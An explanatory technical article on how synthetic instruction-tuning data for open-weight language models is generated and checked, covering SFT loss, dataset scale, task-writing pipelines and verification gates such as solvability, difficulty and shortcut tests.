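# Synthetic instruction-tuning data in open-weight language models: how it is generated and how it is checked

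## What instruction-tuning data is and why models now write most of it

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A developer starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and trains it further on requests paired with good responses. People wrote those responses in the first years of the method, but other language models now write most of them. Model-written training data is called synthetic data. Much of the public evidence about it comes from developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters, and especially from the few fully open releases, which also include the data and code.

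*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on the method, illustrates what tuning changes with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible piece of text. A tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. The base model probably already contained this fact but did not reliably respond to questions with answers.

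### One training example and its loss

A training example for a current reasoning model has three parts: a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer. The prompt might be "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The reasoning trace is the thinking that a model writes out before it answers, such as "From 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours. From 16:50 to 17:05 is another 15 minutes. Check: 14:50 plus 2:15 gives 17:05." The answer is "The journey takes 2 hours and 15 minutes." Software joins the three parts into one string, with special marker tokens to show where the user's turn ends and where the trace starts and stops. Real traces are often thousands of tokens long.

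The model learns from such strings by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training it to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Write $I$ for the prompt and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for the tokens of the response, trace and answer together. The usual loss, as *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes it, is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the prompt:

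$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(C_j \mid I, C_{<j})$$

At each position in the response, the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. The prompt influences every prediction, but its tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model is trained only to write responses.

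The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the tokens in the file, whether or not what they say is true. If the example had ended with "2 hours and 25 minutes", training would have pushed the model towards that figure just as readily. The loss also doesn't weight tokens by importance, so in a response of 8,000 tokens, the few that give the final figure count no more than a few connecting words in the middle of the trace.

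Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss is a convention, and possibly not the best one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared different weights for prompt and response tokens on five language models and three datasets, and the best results came from a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the response. In conversations of several turns, developers also choose whether to count every assistant turn or only the last. With any of these choices, SFT still trains the student model to copy the responses, so whoever writes them determines most of what it learns.

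### What counts as synthetic

Data is synthetic if a model wrote all or part of it, and "part" makes this definition broad. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training (all the training that follows the base model) calls data synthetic if it is "generated in some part from another AI model". The word "another" makes that definition too narrow, because it excludes text a model wrote for its own training. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) tuned the language model GPT-3 on text that GPT-3 itself had written, which is clearly synthetic.

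A human question paired with a model's answer is a synthetic example, because the training loss counts only the response, and a model wrote all of the tokens that the student learns to produce. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open datasets for reasoning, labels questions that people wrote "non-synthetic", including physics questions from the forum StackExchange. That label describes only the prompt. The team had a model answer every question afresh, even where a human answer already existed.

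A model's rewrite of a forum post is also synthetic, though the facts in it came from a person. Unlike an answer from the model's memory, the rewrite can contain information the model did not have. This is relevant to model collapse, the worry that repeated training on model output narrows what models can produce. The rewrite can also contain the poster's mistakes, along with new ones made by the model.

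The label "synthetic" is less clear when a reference answer, the stored solution against which a developer checks responses, comes from running code. An interpreter is not a language model, so the number it prints is not synthetic in itself. But if a model wrote the program, the number will reflect anything the model misunderstood, because running the code shows what the program computes, not whether it answers the question. The sensible course is to call the example synthetic if a model wrote the program, the question or the response, and to record that the final figure came from execution.

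*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes data that fits the label "synthetic" even less neatly. The team took about 21 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository, with the discussion around them) and used a model to add a task description, the developer's reasoning before each change, and a closing summary, none of which were in the record. Software then placed this text around the real files and edits, producing 14.6 million documents that read like coding sessions, with real code but invented reasoning. These documents meet the definition of synthetic, but that word alone would badly mislead readers about their contents. Stating who wrote the prompt, the trace, the answer and the reference is more informative.

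### Why models took over the writing

Price was the first reason to have models write the data. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, or about one cent each. The nearest figure for human work in Lambert's lecture is for preference data, where someone compares answers. Lambert estimates that a person's judgement costs $1 to more than $10 per prompt, and a model's less than a cent. Writing a good answer from scratch presumably takes a person longer than comparing two. Speed matters about as much as price, because a team that can regenerate its dataset quickly can test many more ideas about what to include.

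The quality of model-written data took longer to improve. Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. That result shows how closely a small model can imitate its teacher (the model that writes the examples), but it is little evidence that either was right. Alpaca also named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that models became reliable enough to generate data, or to supervise its generation, with the GPT-4 generation. Earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not, but within a year or two of them, he writes, models wrote far better answers than people did. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared,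 but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. Most pipelines that produce these synthetic sets use a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Reasoning traces are probably the deciding reason that models now write most instruction-tuning data. A person can write a 200-word example answer, but could hardly write a million worked solutions of several thousand words each, including false starts.

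Human work has moved to the start and end of the process. At the start, people supply seeds and raw material, such as forum questions, pull requests, and the 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand with their labmates. At the end, they supply benchmarks and the ground truth behind them. Whether preference data should still come from people is unsettled. Academic studies find that synthetic preferences do about as well as human ones, but Lambert observes that the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

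### How far the scale has grown

The datasets below mark the main steps. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) mixed prompts from public datasets with new synthetic ones for particular skills, and was released with its full recipe. The token counts for Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts3 are Lambert's approximations.

| Dataset | Date | Records | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | December 2022 | 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input–output pairs | about 1.6 million words of output | Wang and colleagues |
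| Alpaca | March 2023 | 52,000 | about 10 million tokens | Taori and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | about 1 million | about 500 million tokens | Lambert and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts3 | June 2025 | 1.2 million | about 10 billion tokens | Guha and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon, mid- and post-training | November 2026 | 106 million | 1.17 trillion tokens | *K2-Horizon* |

Most of the growth up to 2025 came from longer records. Between Alpaca and OpenThoughts3, the number of records rose about 23-fold and the number of tokens about a thousandfold, so the average record went from roughly 190 tokens to more than 8,000. Lambert lists OpenThoughts3's 1.2 million records as prompts, but Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, so there are only about 75,000 questions.

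The last row includes mid-training as well as SFT. Mid-training comes between the base model's main training and post-training and uses smaller, more carefully chosen data. Some of the documents contain no request and response. In SFT alone, the largest K2-Horizon model processed 330 billion tokens, some of them more than once. The OpenThoughts team made five passes over its large datasets, which comes to about 50 billion tokens for OpenThoughts3. On this fairer comparison, the number of tokens processed in SFT grew about sevenfold in a year and a half, far less than the hundredfold the table suggests.

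The order of the training stages also now varies between models. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective of the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well, so RL needs tasks and a scorer but no written responses. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues ran SFT first, then training on preferences between answers, then RL that rewarded a response only when a check confirmed it. In January 2025 the developers of DeepSeek-R1 centred training on large-scale RL and placed rounds of SFT before and between its phases, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team trained five specialists by RL directly from the mid-trained model, merged their weights into a single model, and did SFT last to repair weaknesses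 that evaluation had exposed. Two of its mid-size models went from mid-training to SFT with no RL. The team also mixed agent trajectories, which are full records of a model working through a task with tools, into the data from the start of mid-training. The term "instruction data" therefore now describes what the text looks like rather than the stage at which a model saw it.

### Four meanings of "verified"

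Wang and colleagues checked their data by having one author read 200 examples. Nobody can read 106 million examples, so developers rely on automatic checks. Technical reports use "verified" and related words for four different kinds of claim.

- The task is well posed. The train question fails here if it omits the arrival time. For the coding tasks that the *K2-Horizon* team built for RL, each task needs a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a solution, and the verifier has to reject the original code and accept the reference solution.
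- The answer is correct. For an early dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, Guha and colleagues compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran unit tests on code, then dropped the responses that failed.
- The record is well formed. The trace is present, the markers are in place, and every tool that the model calls is one that the record declares. A record can pass with the wrong journey time in it.
- The data improves the trained model. Inspecting the data cannot establish this. Someone has to train a model on it, train another on an alternative, and compare the two on benchmarks.

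Counts of samples with similar labels may therefore not be comparable. The 600,000 "verified" samples in OpenThoughts2-1M passed a check on their answers, whereas the 16.6 million "accepted" examples that the *K2-Horizon* team drew from 30 public datasets passed a check on their structure. The team states that passing this check does not make the content correct.

In the sample of 200 Self-Instruct records, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. At least a third of the records therefore paired a valid task with a bad answer. Training on the full set still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty outputs still had the right format or were partly right. Untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant,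 repetitive text and did not stop, so it could learn even from wrong answers in the right format.

That model was weak and had a lot to learn about format. Correctness may matter more for a strong model, but the evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. In 2025, Guha and colleagues tried a range of answer filters on reasoning data, and none gave a significant improvement over training on all the answers.

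## How synthetic tasks are written

A task is a prompt together with whatever a model needs to attempt it, such as files, tools or a code repository. Developers want synthetic tasks to cover many subjects and kinds of work, resemble requests that people make, and be achievable with the materials provided. These aims partly conflict, because unusual requests are more likely to be ones that nobody would make or that a model can't carry out with the tools it has.

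Most of the steps in recent pipelines exist because the obvious way to get a million tasks, asking a model for one a million times, works badly.

### What goes wrong when a model invents tasks

A model given a free choice tends to repeat itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) demonstrates this with two possible answers, A and B. When the researchers asked a model to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. When they asked it to draw one answer per call, it returned A in all 200 calls. A 30% probability would have produced B about 60 times, so the probabilities the model sampled from did not match the distribution it had described.

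Models prompted to write tasks also produce too little variety. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and academic partners, describes SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team first tried prompting a single large model with a rotating set of instructions, but the resulting queries had a narrow range of phrasings and formats.

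Training can reduce the gap between a model's statements and its samples, but it may weaken the model's other abilities. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), ordinary supervised training brought the samples closest to their targets, but the model lost 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 23 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A pipeline that only needs a random choice can use a few lines of code instead.

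Invented tasks are also often impossible. *K2-Horizon* found that a model given only the name of a website writes fluent browsing tasks that rely on filters, tools or pages the site doesn't have. It also found that models asked to make up the data behind a simulated tool produced simplistic results, often a single line.

### Writing tasks from real sources

The first remedy is to give the model real material and ask for a task based on it. Pull requests suit coding tasks because each one records a change that somebody wanted and managed to make. The *K2-Horizon* team kept merged pull requests that changed between one and fifteen files and removed routine version updates. They then gave a model the description, the changed code and the original files, and had it write a task that the change would fulfil, without mentioning the pull request. The titles alone would not work as instructions.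 For example, one pull request for a small game is titled "Fix: qol" and includes both bug fixes and new sound effects.

Nobody checked the solutions to these tasks, so the team tried to avoid tasks that were too hard, which would mostly yield wrong solutions, or too easy, which would teach little. It adjusted the difficulty by giving hints at five levels of detail. The lowest level is a request of one to three sentences, and the highest names the files, functions and design decisions involved. Small changes got one of the two lowest levels 65% of the time, and large changes got one of the two highest equally often. The requests also varied in style, layout and the persona of the person asking.

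The team varied the tasks but overlooked the environment. The repository was in a folder called /workspace in all 2.3 million recorded attempts, and the trained model came to rely on that location. When evaluations put the repository elsewhere, the model still looked for /workspace, and the pass rate fell by 40%. This is the clearest evidence in the report that leaving out one kind of variety can damage a model, and no review of the prompts would have caught the problem.

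For browsing tasks, the team reversed the usual order by looking at each website before writing tasks for it. It took the addresses of 84 sites from two existing benchmarks, but not the benchmarks' instructions, and expanded the list to 544 candidates. Software visited each site, discarded those that failed to load, and saved the homepages of the rest. A model then wrote tasks that start from something visible on the page and refer only to content that the page gives evidence of.

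This method rules out the crudest failures, such as a request to use a filter on a page that has no filters. The team's claim that it guarantees feasibility by construction seems too strong, though. A homepage can show that a shop has a search box, but not that the third step of a purchase will work, and a live site can change before anyone attempts the task.

Synthetic tasks can also be based on real questions. For research conversations, the team started with the 1.01 million training queries in MS MARCO, a public collection of search-engine questions. They had a model rewrite 565,000 of these in five ways, such as asking for a comparison with a related concept or asking about the underlying mechanism. This produced 3.83 million queries.

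The table gives published sizes for several of the team's pipelines. They count different things, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| *K2-Horizon* pipeline | Raw material | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Long-document questions | long web pages, papers, books and code | 6.48 million conversations |
| Coding | pull requests | 2.3 million attempts |
| Research conversations | search-engine queries | 1.84 million conversations |
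| Science dialogues | chemical reaction records and science questions | 565,699 dialogues |
| Office work, public files | about 115,000 documents from the web | 329,200 attempts |
| Office work, repository files | 1.3 million files in code repositories | 154,888 attempts |
| Browsing | 544 candidate web addresses | 45,000 attempts |
| Science problems | Stack Exchange (5,517) and research papers (3,703) | 9,220 tasks |

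### Drawing the variation outside the model

Using real sources does not guarantee variety. When several of the *K2-Horizon* team's agents looked for science problems in the same source, they converged on a few types. In materials science, most of their tasks were about elastic tensors and Debye temperatures until the team assigned each agent its own subfield. Similarly, in the browsing pipeline, a model without further guidance mostly wrote short look-up questions.

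Developers remedy this by taking the choice away from the model. They list the ways a task can vary, ordinary software picks a value for each, and the model writes a task to fit. In the browsing pipeline, the software draws one of four difficulty levels and one of four ambiguity levels. For each pair, the model writes five tasks, one for each of five intentions. Looking something up is only one of those intentions, so it accounts for only one in five of the tasks the model writes.

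SYNTH applies this idea to every query. For each one, a sampler makes independent draws on up to six axes:

- query type: information retrieval, problem-solving, analytical, comparative, predictive or integrative
- complexity: simple, moderate or complex
- user: expert, professional or informal reader
- style, in a later subset: direct, indirect or oral
- language, from the set that the corpus covers
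- result: positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%) or ambiguous (5%)

The options within each axis other than language are equally likely, and only the odds for the result are deliberately skewed. Excluding language, the axes allow 648 combinations. The team trained a small model on examples of passages, constraints and matching queries, and this model then writes the query.

The result axis determines whether a query should get a confident answer. SYNTH uses each seed passage about 100 times, so on average about 20 of the queries from each passage call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without them, every query would be answerable from its passage, and the model would learn that every question has an answer.

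*It's All Training* reports that its largest model, when asked about roughly 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seed articles, abstained on 67% of them, compared with 7% for a model of similar active size trained on web text. The largest model also abstained on 20% of subjects that were in its training data, which is a real drawback. It is unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the 20% of queries, because the paper's data ablations swap the corpus or remove the reasoning traces and do not test the result axis separately.

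The *K2-Horizon* team also included unanswerable questions, but identified them after they were written. A model wrote factual questions from passages, and a later review replaced the answer with "[IDK]" wherever the question depended on one particular source or an unstated date, as when a question asked for the calorie count of an unnamed version of a product. With this method, the share of unanswerable questions depends on what the model wrote, whereas SYNTH fixes it in advance. The advantage of a later review is that it is based on the actual question, while SYNTH relies on its query model to write an absurd query when the draw calls for one.

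Independent draws can produce combinations that make little sense. The pull-request pipeline avoids one such mismatch by making the level of hints depend on the size of the change. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for building these pipelines supports this kind of dependence. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets as tables in which some columns come from samplers and others from models. One sampler's odds can depend on an earlier column, and a rule can keep one value below another. A developer can then count the accepted records and compare the mix with the plan, which is hard to do when the plan is a request to "be diverse".

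Some evidence suggests that sampled variety helps the trained model. Early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained or lost as much as 15 percentage points depending on the wording of the same question. The developers took 50 handwritten combinations of introduction and answer format, varied them on six sampled axes, and used the results in 75% of the relevant training prompts. Greco and colleagues report that sensitivity to phrasing roughly halved. This supports varying the phrasing, but it doesn't show that a sampler works better than asking a model for many phrasings at once.

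SYNTH's developers chose the sampling odds themselves, while *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) takes them from real examples. Software identifies the categories by which the examples differ and measures how common each is, a sampler draws a combination, and the model only writes it out. This made the output more diverse and closer to the real distribution on weather reports, simulated users, web pages and other material.

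A pipeline can also vary its requests by attaching a persona, a description of an invented person, to each one, so that a retired nurse and a trainee electrician ask for help in different ways. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-USA contains a million invented Americans. A statistical model built from census tables draws attributes such as age, sex, location and education together, so that they occur in realistic combinations, and a language model then writes the description. When NVIDIA's developers tried a language model alone, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. The Allen Institute for AI used the collection to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. But census data doesn't show who writes to AI assistants or what they want, so personas are better evidence that requests are varied than that they are realistic.

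### One task, from spreadsheet to request

The *K2-Horizon* pipeline for office files combines real sources with outside sampling. The steps and counts below are the team's, but the theatre, its spreadsheet and the e-mail are invented examples.

1. **Find a file.** The repositories behind the pull requests contain 1.3 million PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. One is a workbook of ticket sales from the website of a community theatre.
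2. **Match it to a kind of work.** An agent compares the file with 57 templates, based on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each template describes a cluster of office tasks and the files they need. About three-quarters of the classified files match none of them. The workbook fits a template for reconciling sales records.
3. **Propose the ways the task could vary.** A second agent reads the file, the template and a long description of how office work varies. The description contains no sample tasks, so there are none to imitate. The agent suggests several axes: the product could be a corrected workbook or a one-page memo, a second source could be absent, agree or conflict, and the request could leave the period or the treatment of refunds unstated.
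4. **Draw.** Software outside the model picks a memo, a conflicting source and unstated refunds.
5. **Write a brief.** The same agent works out what the draw means for this file. The box office has its own sales report, which differs for two performances because it counts refunded tickets.
6. **Write the task.** A fresh agent reads the file, the template, the brief and a second long description, this one about how managers phrase requests and how untidy real files are. It writes the e-mail and prepares the folder, including the box-office report, which has to be made up.

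The finished request might read: "The board meets Thursday and I need a page on how the spring run sold. The box office sent its own numbers and they don't match ours. Can you work out why, and tell me which to use?"

The pipeline produced 170,520 tasks this way, about a third of them with made-up companion files. The team also trained the model on records of the agents writing the tasks, so its training data included examples of both writing tasks and completing them.

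The main difference from SYNTH is that steps 3 and 4 divide the work between the agent, which proposes options for the particular file, and the sampler, which chooses among them. These options fit the file better than a fixed list would, but they are limited to what the agent proposes. If it proposes similar axes for every spreadsheet, the tasks will still resemble one another. In the theatre example, a model also invented the conflict between two sources, which is the part of the task that needs the most thought.

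The team's other office pipeline uses a fixed list. It starts from public web documents, and the sampler chooses the file format, kind of work, complexity, need for outside research, stakes and audience, occupation, and style. The team reports counts for both pipelines but does not compare models trained on one or the other.

### Building tasks from structure

Tasks that involve many tools are hard to base on a document, because the tools have to work together. The third remedy is to build a small world first and derive the tasks from it. One *K2-Horizon* pipeline starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking. A model designs a database, fills it with records in an order that keeps the references between tables valid, and writes the tools that read and change it. The agent that later attempts the task sees only the tools.

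Software then analyses how the tools depend on one another and represents this as a graph. Each tool is a point, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the first supplies a value the second needs, or changes the database in a way the second relies on. Any path through the graph is a candidate task. For example, one tool might find flights and return a flight number, a second might need that number to reserve a seat and return a booking code, and a third might need the booking code to take payment. The path through these three tools becomes a request to find, book and pay for a flight.

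The pipeline turns the path into a program that carries it out, works backwards to a starting database in which the program can succeed, and adds irrelevant records as distractions. A model then writes the request and a check for the result. Because the path consists of real tools in a workable order, a task can't require a tool that doesn't exist. Candidate tasks must still pass tests of solvability and difficulty before they are used.

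Because a workable path may not be one anyone would want to follow, the team built a second pipeline around real jobs. It collected tools from a public registry of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and kept those that returned real data. It then matched the servers to tasks from O*NET, and a model wrote workplace requests that need tools from more than one server. A request must not name the tools. It must contain every detail the agent needs, except in a variant that withholds one to three details so that the agent has to ask for them.

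These live tools were too slow and unstable to use at scale, so a language model simulates them, generating plausible results from their documentation and the history so far. Another model simulates the user in a separate session, where the agent's messages appear as user messages and the simulated user's appear as assistant messages. This session does not include the agent's reasoning or tool calls.

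Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on its open-weight model Kimi K2 had already described such a pipeline. The developers gathered more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, then generated agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks suited to each agent. Models played the users, each with a persona, and simulated the tools, including partial failures and changes that carried over from one call to the next. Simulation makes this scale practical, but a model simulating a tool, unlike a real database, can contradict what it returned earlier.

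Taxonomies are a simpler kind of structure. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (Kim, 2026) describes a Korean dataset of 303,581 questions and answers that a model wrote without any example questions. The model works from a list of 1,084 academic and professional disciplines. For each discipline, it drafts a class session and then a homework question on it, at one of nine difficulty levels. No discipline accounts for more than 0.27% of the questions, and only one question is an exact repeat.

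Kim also searched for near-duplicates in a random sample of 5,000 questions and found none, but this is limited evidence that the full dataset has few. If 1% of the questions each had one near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset, a sample of that size would contain at least one complete pair less than half the time. The test also compares short runs of characters, so it would miss a question repeated in different words. The finding that the questions are spread evenly over subjects is more secure.

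### Where the prompts in Nemotron 3 Ultra come from

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, shows how much a large release still depends on existing prompts. The table lists the main sources for the model's supervised fine-tuning, with counts where NVIDIA publishes them.

| Domain | Where the prompts come from | Published count |
|---|---|---|
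| Mathematics | problems from earlier NVIDIA datasets | 3.7 million, excluding proofs |
| Programming contests | Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites | 3.5 million |
| Hardware design | designs from open-source repositories | about 1.2 million |
| Terminal use | public coding and mathematics sets, and tasks written by a model | about 370,000 |
| Safety | 45,000 examples from an earlier release, with translations into six languages | about 135,000 |
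| Graphics-processor code | open-source libraries and NVIDIA's own interfaces | about 100,000 |
| Search | paths through Wikidata, a public research dataset, and hard questions from data vendors | 21,700 from the public dataset |
| Software issues | four public collections of GitHub issues | none |
| Chat | real conversations from LMArena and WildChat | none |
| Conversations with tools | a fully synthetic six-stage pipeline with simulated users and tools | none |

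The counts are of training examples, not distinct prompts. Contest sites have far fewer than 3.5 million problems, so many of those examples must be separate answers to the same problems. Most of the volume in the two largest domains probably comes from repeatedly answering existing problems.

Models write more of the prompt where existing collections are insufficient. The hardware tasks start from a working design. Either a model writes a specification that the design satisfies, or a bug is inserted into the design and the task is to remove it. For chat, a person writes the opening message, and a model then plays the user, following handwritten strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

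To create search tasks, the developers take a random walk of four to eight steps through Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and turn the path into a question. Greco and colleagues report that a pipeline of this kind for the preceding model, Nemotron 3 Super, produced 24,000 questions from 50,000 starting points, which led to about 7,000 usable search records.

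## How a synthetic task is tested before it is used

A training example can have a bad answer or a bad task. A working verifier should catch a wrong answer to a reasonable request. A bad task is harder to catch, because the verifier can work as its author intended and still accept wrong responses. Suppose the train question from the opening section omits the arrival time, but its reference answer is still 2 hours and 15 minutes. The verifier rejects a response that points out the missing time and accepts one that guesses 2 hours and 15 minutes, so every accepted example trains the student model to invent a journey time.

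An ambiguous task has a similar effect, since it rewards whichever reading its writer had in mind. An impossible task wastes computing time, and a model learns little from a trivially easy one. Developers therefore put tasks through tests, called gates, and discard or repair those that fail. The gates in the *K2-Horizon* pipelines check four properties: whether a task can be solved, whether it needs the material that comes with it, whether its difficulty suits current models, and whether its wording is complete and unambiguous. The team did not apply every gate to every kind of task.

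### Solvability

The *K2-Horizon* team puts each of the flight-booking tasks described earlier through a triple check, using the program that carries out the task as its reference solution:

- The reference solution runs to the end. A crash means that a tool is broken or that a record it needs is missing.
- The verifier accepts the database that the solution leaves behind. If it doesn't, it is looking for something that the right actions don't produce, such as a booking in another passenger's name.
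- The verifier rejects the starting database. Otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Software then checks for other faults, such as invented values and steps in the wrong order. Finally, a model attempts the task several times, and the team drops the task if no attempt succeeds.

The equivalent for coding tasks is the test on original and reference code described in the opening section. About 64,000 environments passed it. A model then read the record of a solver's attempt at each task and looked for faults such as a missing package or tests that never ran. Only 38,000 of the environments earned a high-quality rating after this review.

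Both tests use only one correct solution, so they can't show that the verifier would accept a different one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked for this problem in SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks from real GitHub issues. The tasks had already passed much the same test. Two models looked for parts of each task's tests that might reject a correct fix, then wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered a reasonable reading of the issue. One issue asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts during training, all added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only that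 test.

The triple check can also fail if the reference solution and the verifier use the same wrong formula, because they then agree with each other and reject every correct answer. *K2-Horizon* reports that, among its science problems, this was the most common reason a task wrongly appeared too hard for a model to solve in four attempts. The remedy is an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. Some zero scores reflect real difficulty. On one materials-science task, all four attempts converted GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying.

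### Necessity

A solvable task may not require the skill its developers want to teach. For example, a question about how much a retailer's debt rose between its March and September filings can be answered from the September filing alone if that filing prints the March figure for comparison.

To test whether a question needs more than one document, the *K2-Horizon* team runs an ablation, an experiment that removes something to see whether it matters. A model first answers the question from the full set of documents. A model then answers it again from each required document alone, with the same prompt format. If any of these single-document answers matches the first answer, the team rejects the question.

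The ablation removes the clearest failures but doesn't show that a question needs every document. A question written to require five documents will pass even if two are enough. Testing every pair would catch this, but five documents make ten pairs, and each test requires another long prompt.

The ablation can also reject good questions when there are few possible answers. If the question is which of three companies grew fastest, a model with only one company's report might guess correctly. If it guesses once with each of the three reports, with a one-in-three chance each time, at least one guess will be right about 70% of the time. The ablation therefore probably favours questions about exact figures over simple comparisons.

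The same idea works for other materials. In one of the team's science pipelines, a smaller model tries each question with and without the supporting text, and the most valuable questions are those it can answer only with the text. *Micius-Flash* (2026), the report on an open model for semiconductor engineering, says the developers discard a visual question if a text-only model can answer it.

### Difficulty

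The *K2-Horizon* team tests the difficulty of search questions with and without search tools. A strong model without search tools must fail all eight of its attempts, which is evidence that the question needs retrieval. An agent with a search tool must then succeed at least once in eight attempts, which is evidence that the question can be answered. The agent's success rate over its first four attempts must also stay below a ceiling that varies with the intended difficulty.

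Eight attempts give a rough measurement. If a model recalls the answer with probability $m$ on each independent attempt, the question passes the memory test with probability $(1-m)^8$. A question whose answer the model recalls one time in ten passes 43% of the time, so the dataset will still contain some questions that don't strictly need a search. The gate can also reject valid questions. An agent that succeeds with probability $r$ per attempt solves the question at least once with probability $1-(1-r)^8$. If it succeeds one time in twenty, the gate rejects a valid question about two-thirds of the time.

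The difficulty of questions still needs to be measured even when the writing model is asked for harder ones. In the team's early tests on science questions, simply asking had little effect. Telling the model which of its previous questions a smaller model had solved worked better.

### Self-containment and resistance to guessing

The writer of a task often knows things that the solver doesn't. This is a particular risk in the *K2-Horizon* pipeline for machine-learning theory, which turns the proof in a research paper into a series of subproblems and requires the solver to get them all right. The proof may depend on an assumption that the paper introduces ten pages earlier.

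The team finds such gaps with a cold solver, a model that attempts the task from its text alone and reports any missing assumption or ambiguous wording. The pipeline then adds the assumption or clarifies the wording. Another check compares the reference answers with the theorem in the paper, in case the rewriting has changed the result.

A shortcut probe tests whether a solver can pass without doing the derivation. It submits guesses and answers copied from the question to the real checker. For example, a task might give an error bound of $\sqrt{1/n}$ for one dimension and ask for the bound in $d$ dimensions, which is $\sqrt{d/n}$. A checker that tried only $d=1$ would accept the given bound copied unchanged. The team tightens or rejects any task whose checker accepts such an answer.

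In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues repaired some of the faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Successes on those tasks rose by an average of 2.1 in eight attempts, while unchanged tasks showed no rise when the researchers measured them again. On one task, adding a single sentence raised successes from zero to seven. Repair is difficult, though, and only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed a further audit.

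There is also some evidence that shortcuts harm training. *Meta-Task* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for agents that use the command line, compares training on 5,004 attempts that passed their tests with training on the 3,221 that remained after a model also reviewed them for quality. The review mainly removed attempts at tasks that gave too much away, for example in code comments or overly complete files of expected output, along with some very short attempts. The model trained on the smaller set scored 3.3 points higher. Checking only the answers would not have removed any of the discarded attempts.

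### One search question through the gates

This example uses the tests that search questions must pass in the *K2-Horizon* pipeline, but the bridge, the people and the results are invented. The pipeline starts from the answer, a little-known architect, and follows links between Wikipedia articles to a town whose railway station he designed, then to an engineer born there, and then to the engineer's best-known work, the Vellin Bridge. The question follows the links in reverse: "Who designed the railway station in the birthplace of the engineer who built the Vellin Bridge?"

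The pipeline must find a passage that supports the relation in each link, or it drops the whole chain. Without this check, the architect might be someone the town's article mentions only because he died there, and the question would have the wrong answer.

The pipeline then lists everyone who fits the final relation. The town has had two stations, designed by different architects, so the pipeline adds the detail that the architect also designed theatres, which is true of only one of them. Without this detail, an agent could correctly name the other architect and be marked wrong.

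To make the question harder, the pipeline describes the engineer as a former clockmaker and the town as a river port with a glassworks. Software rejects any rewrite that still contains either name. An agent given the town's name could ignore the bridge and the engineer.

A strong model then tries eight times to answer the question from memory and fails each time. Without this test, the dataset could include a question the model can already answer, and the training record would contain a search the model didn't need.

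An agent with the search tool gets the answer in three of eight attempts. This makes it unlikely that the descriptions are too vague to identify anyone, or that the search index lacks the passage about the station. One of the first four attempts succeeded, a rate of 25%, so the question passes if the ceiling for such questions is 75%. Without a ceiling, the pipeline would also keep questions that appear to need three steps but whose wording leads straight to the architect's article.

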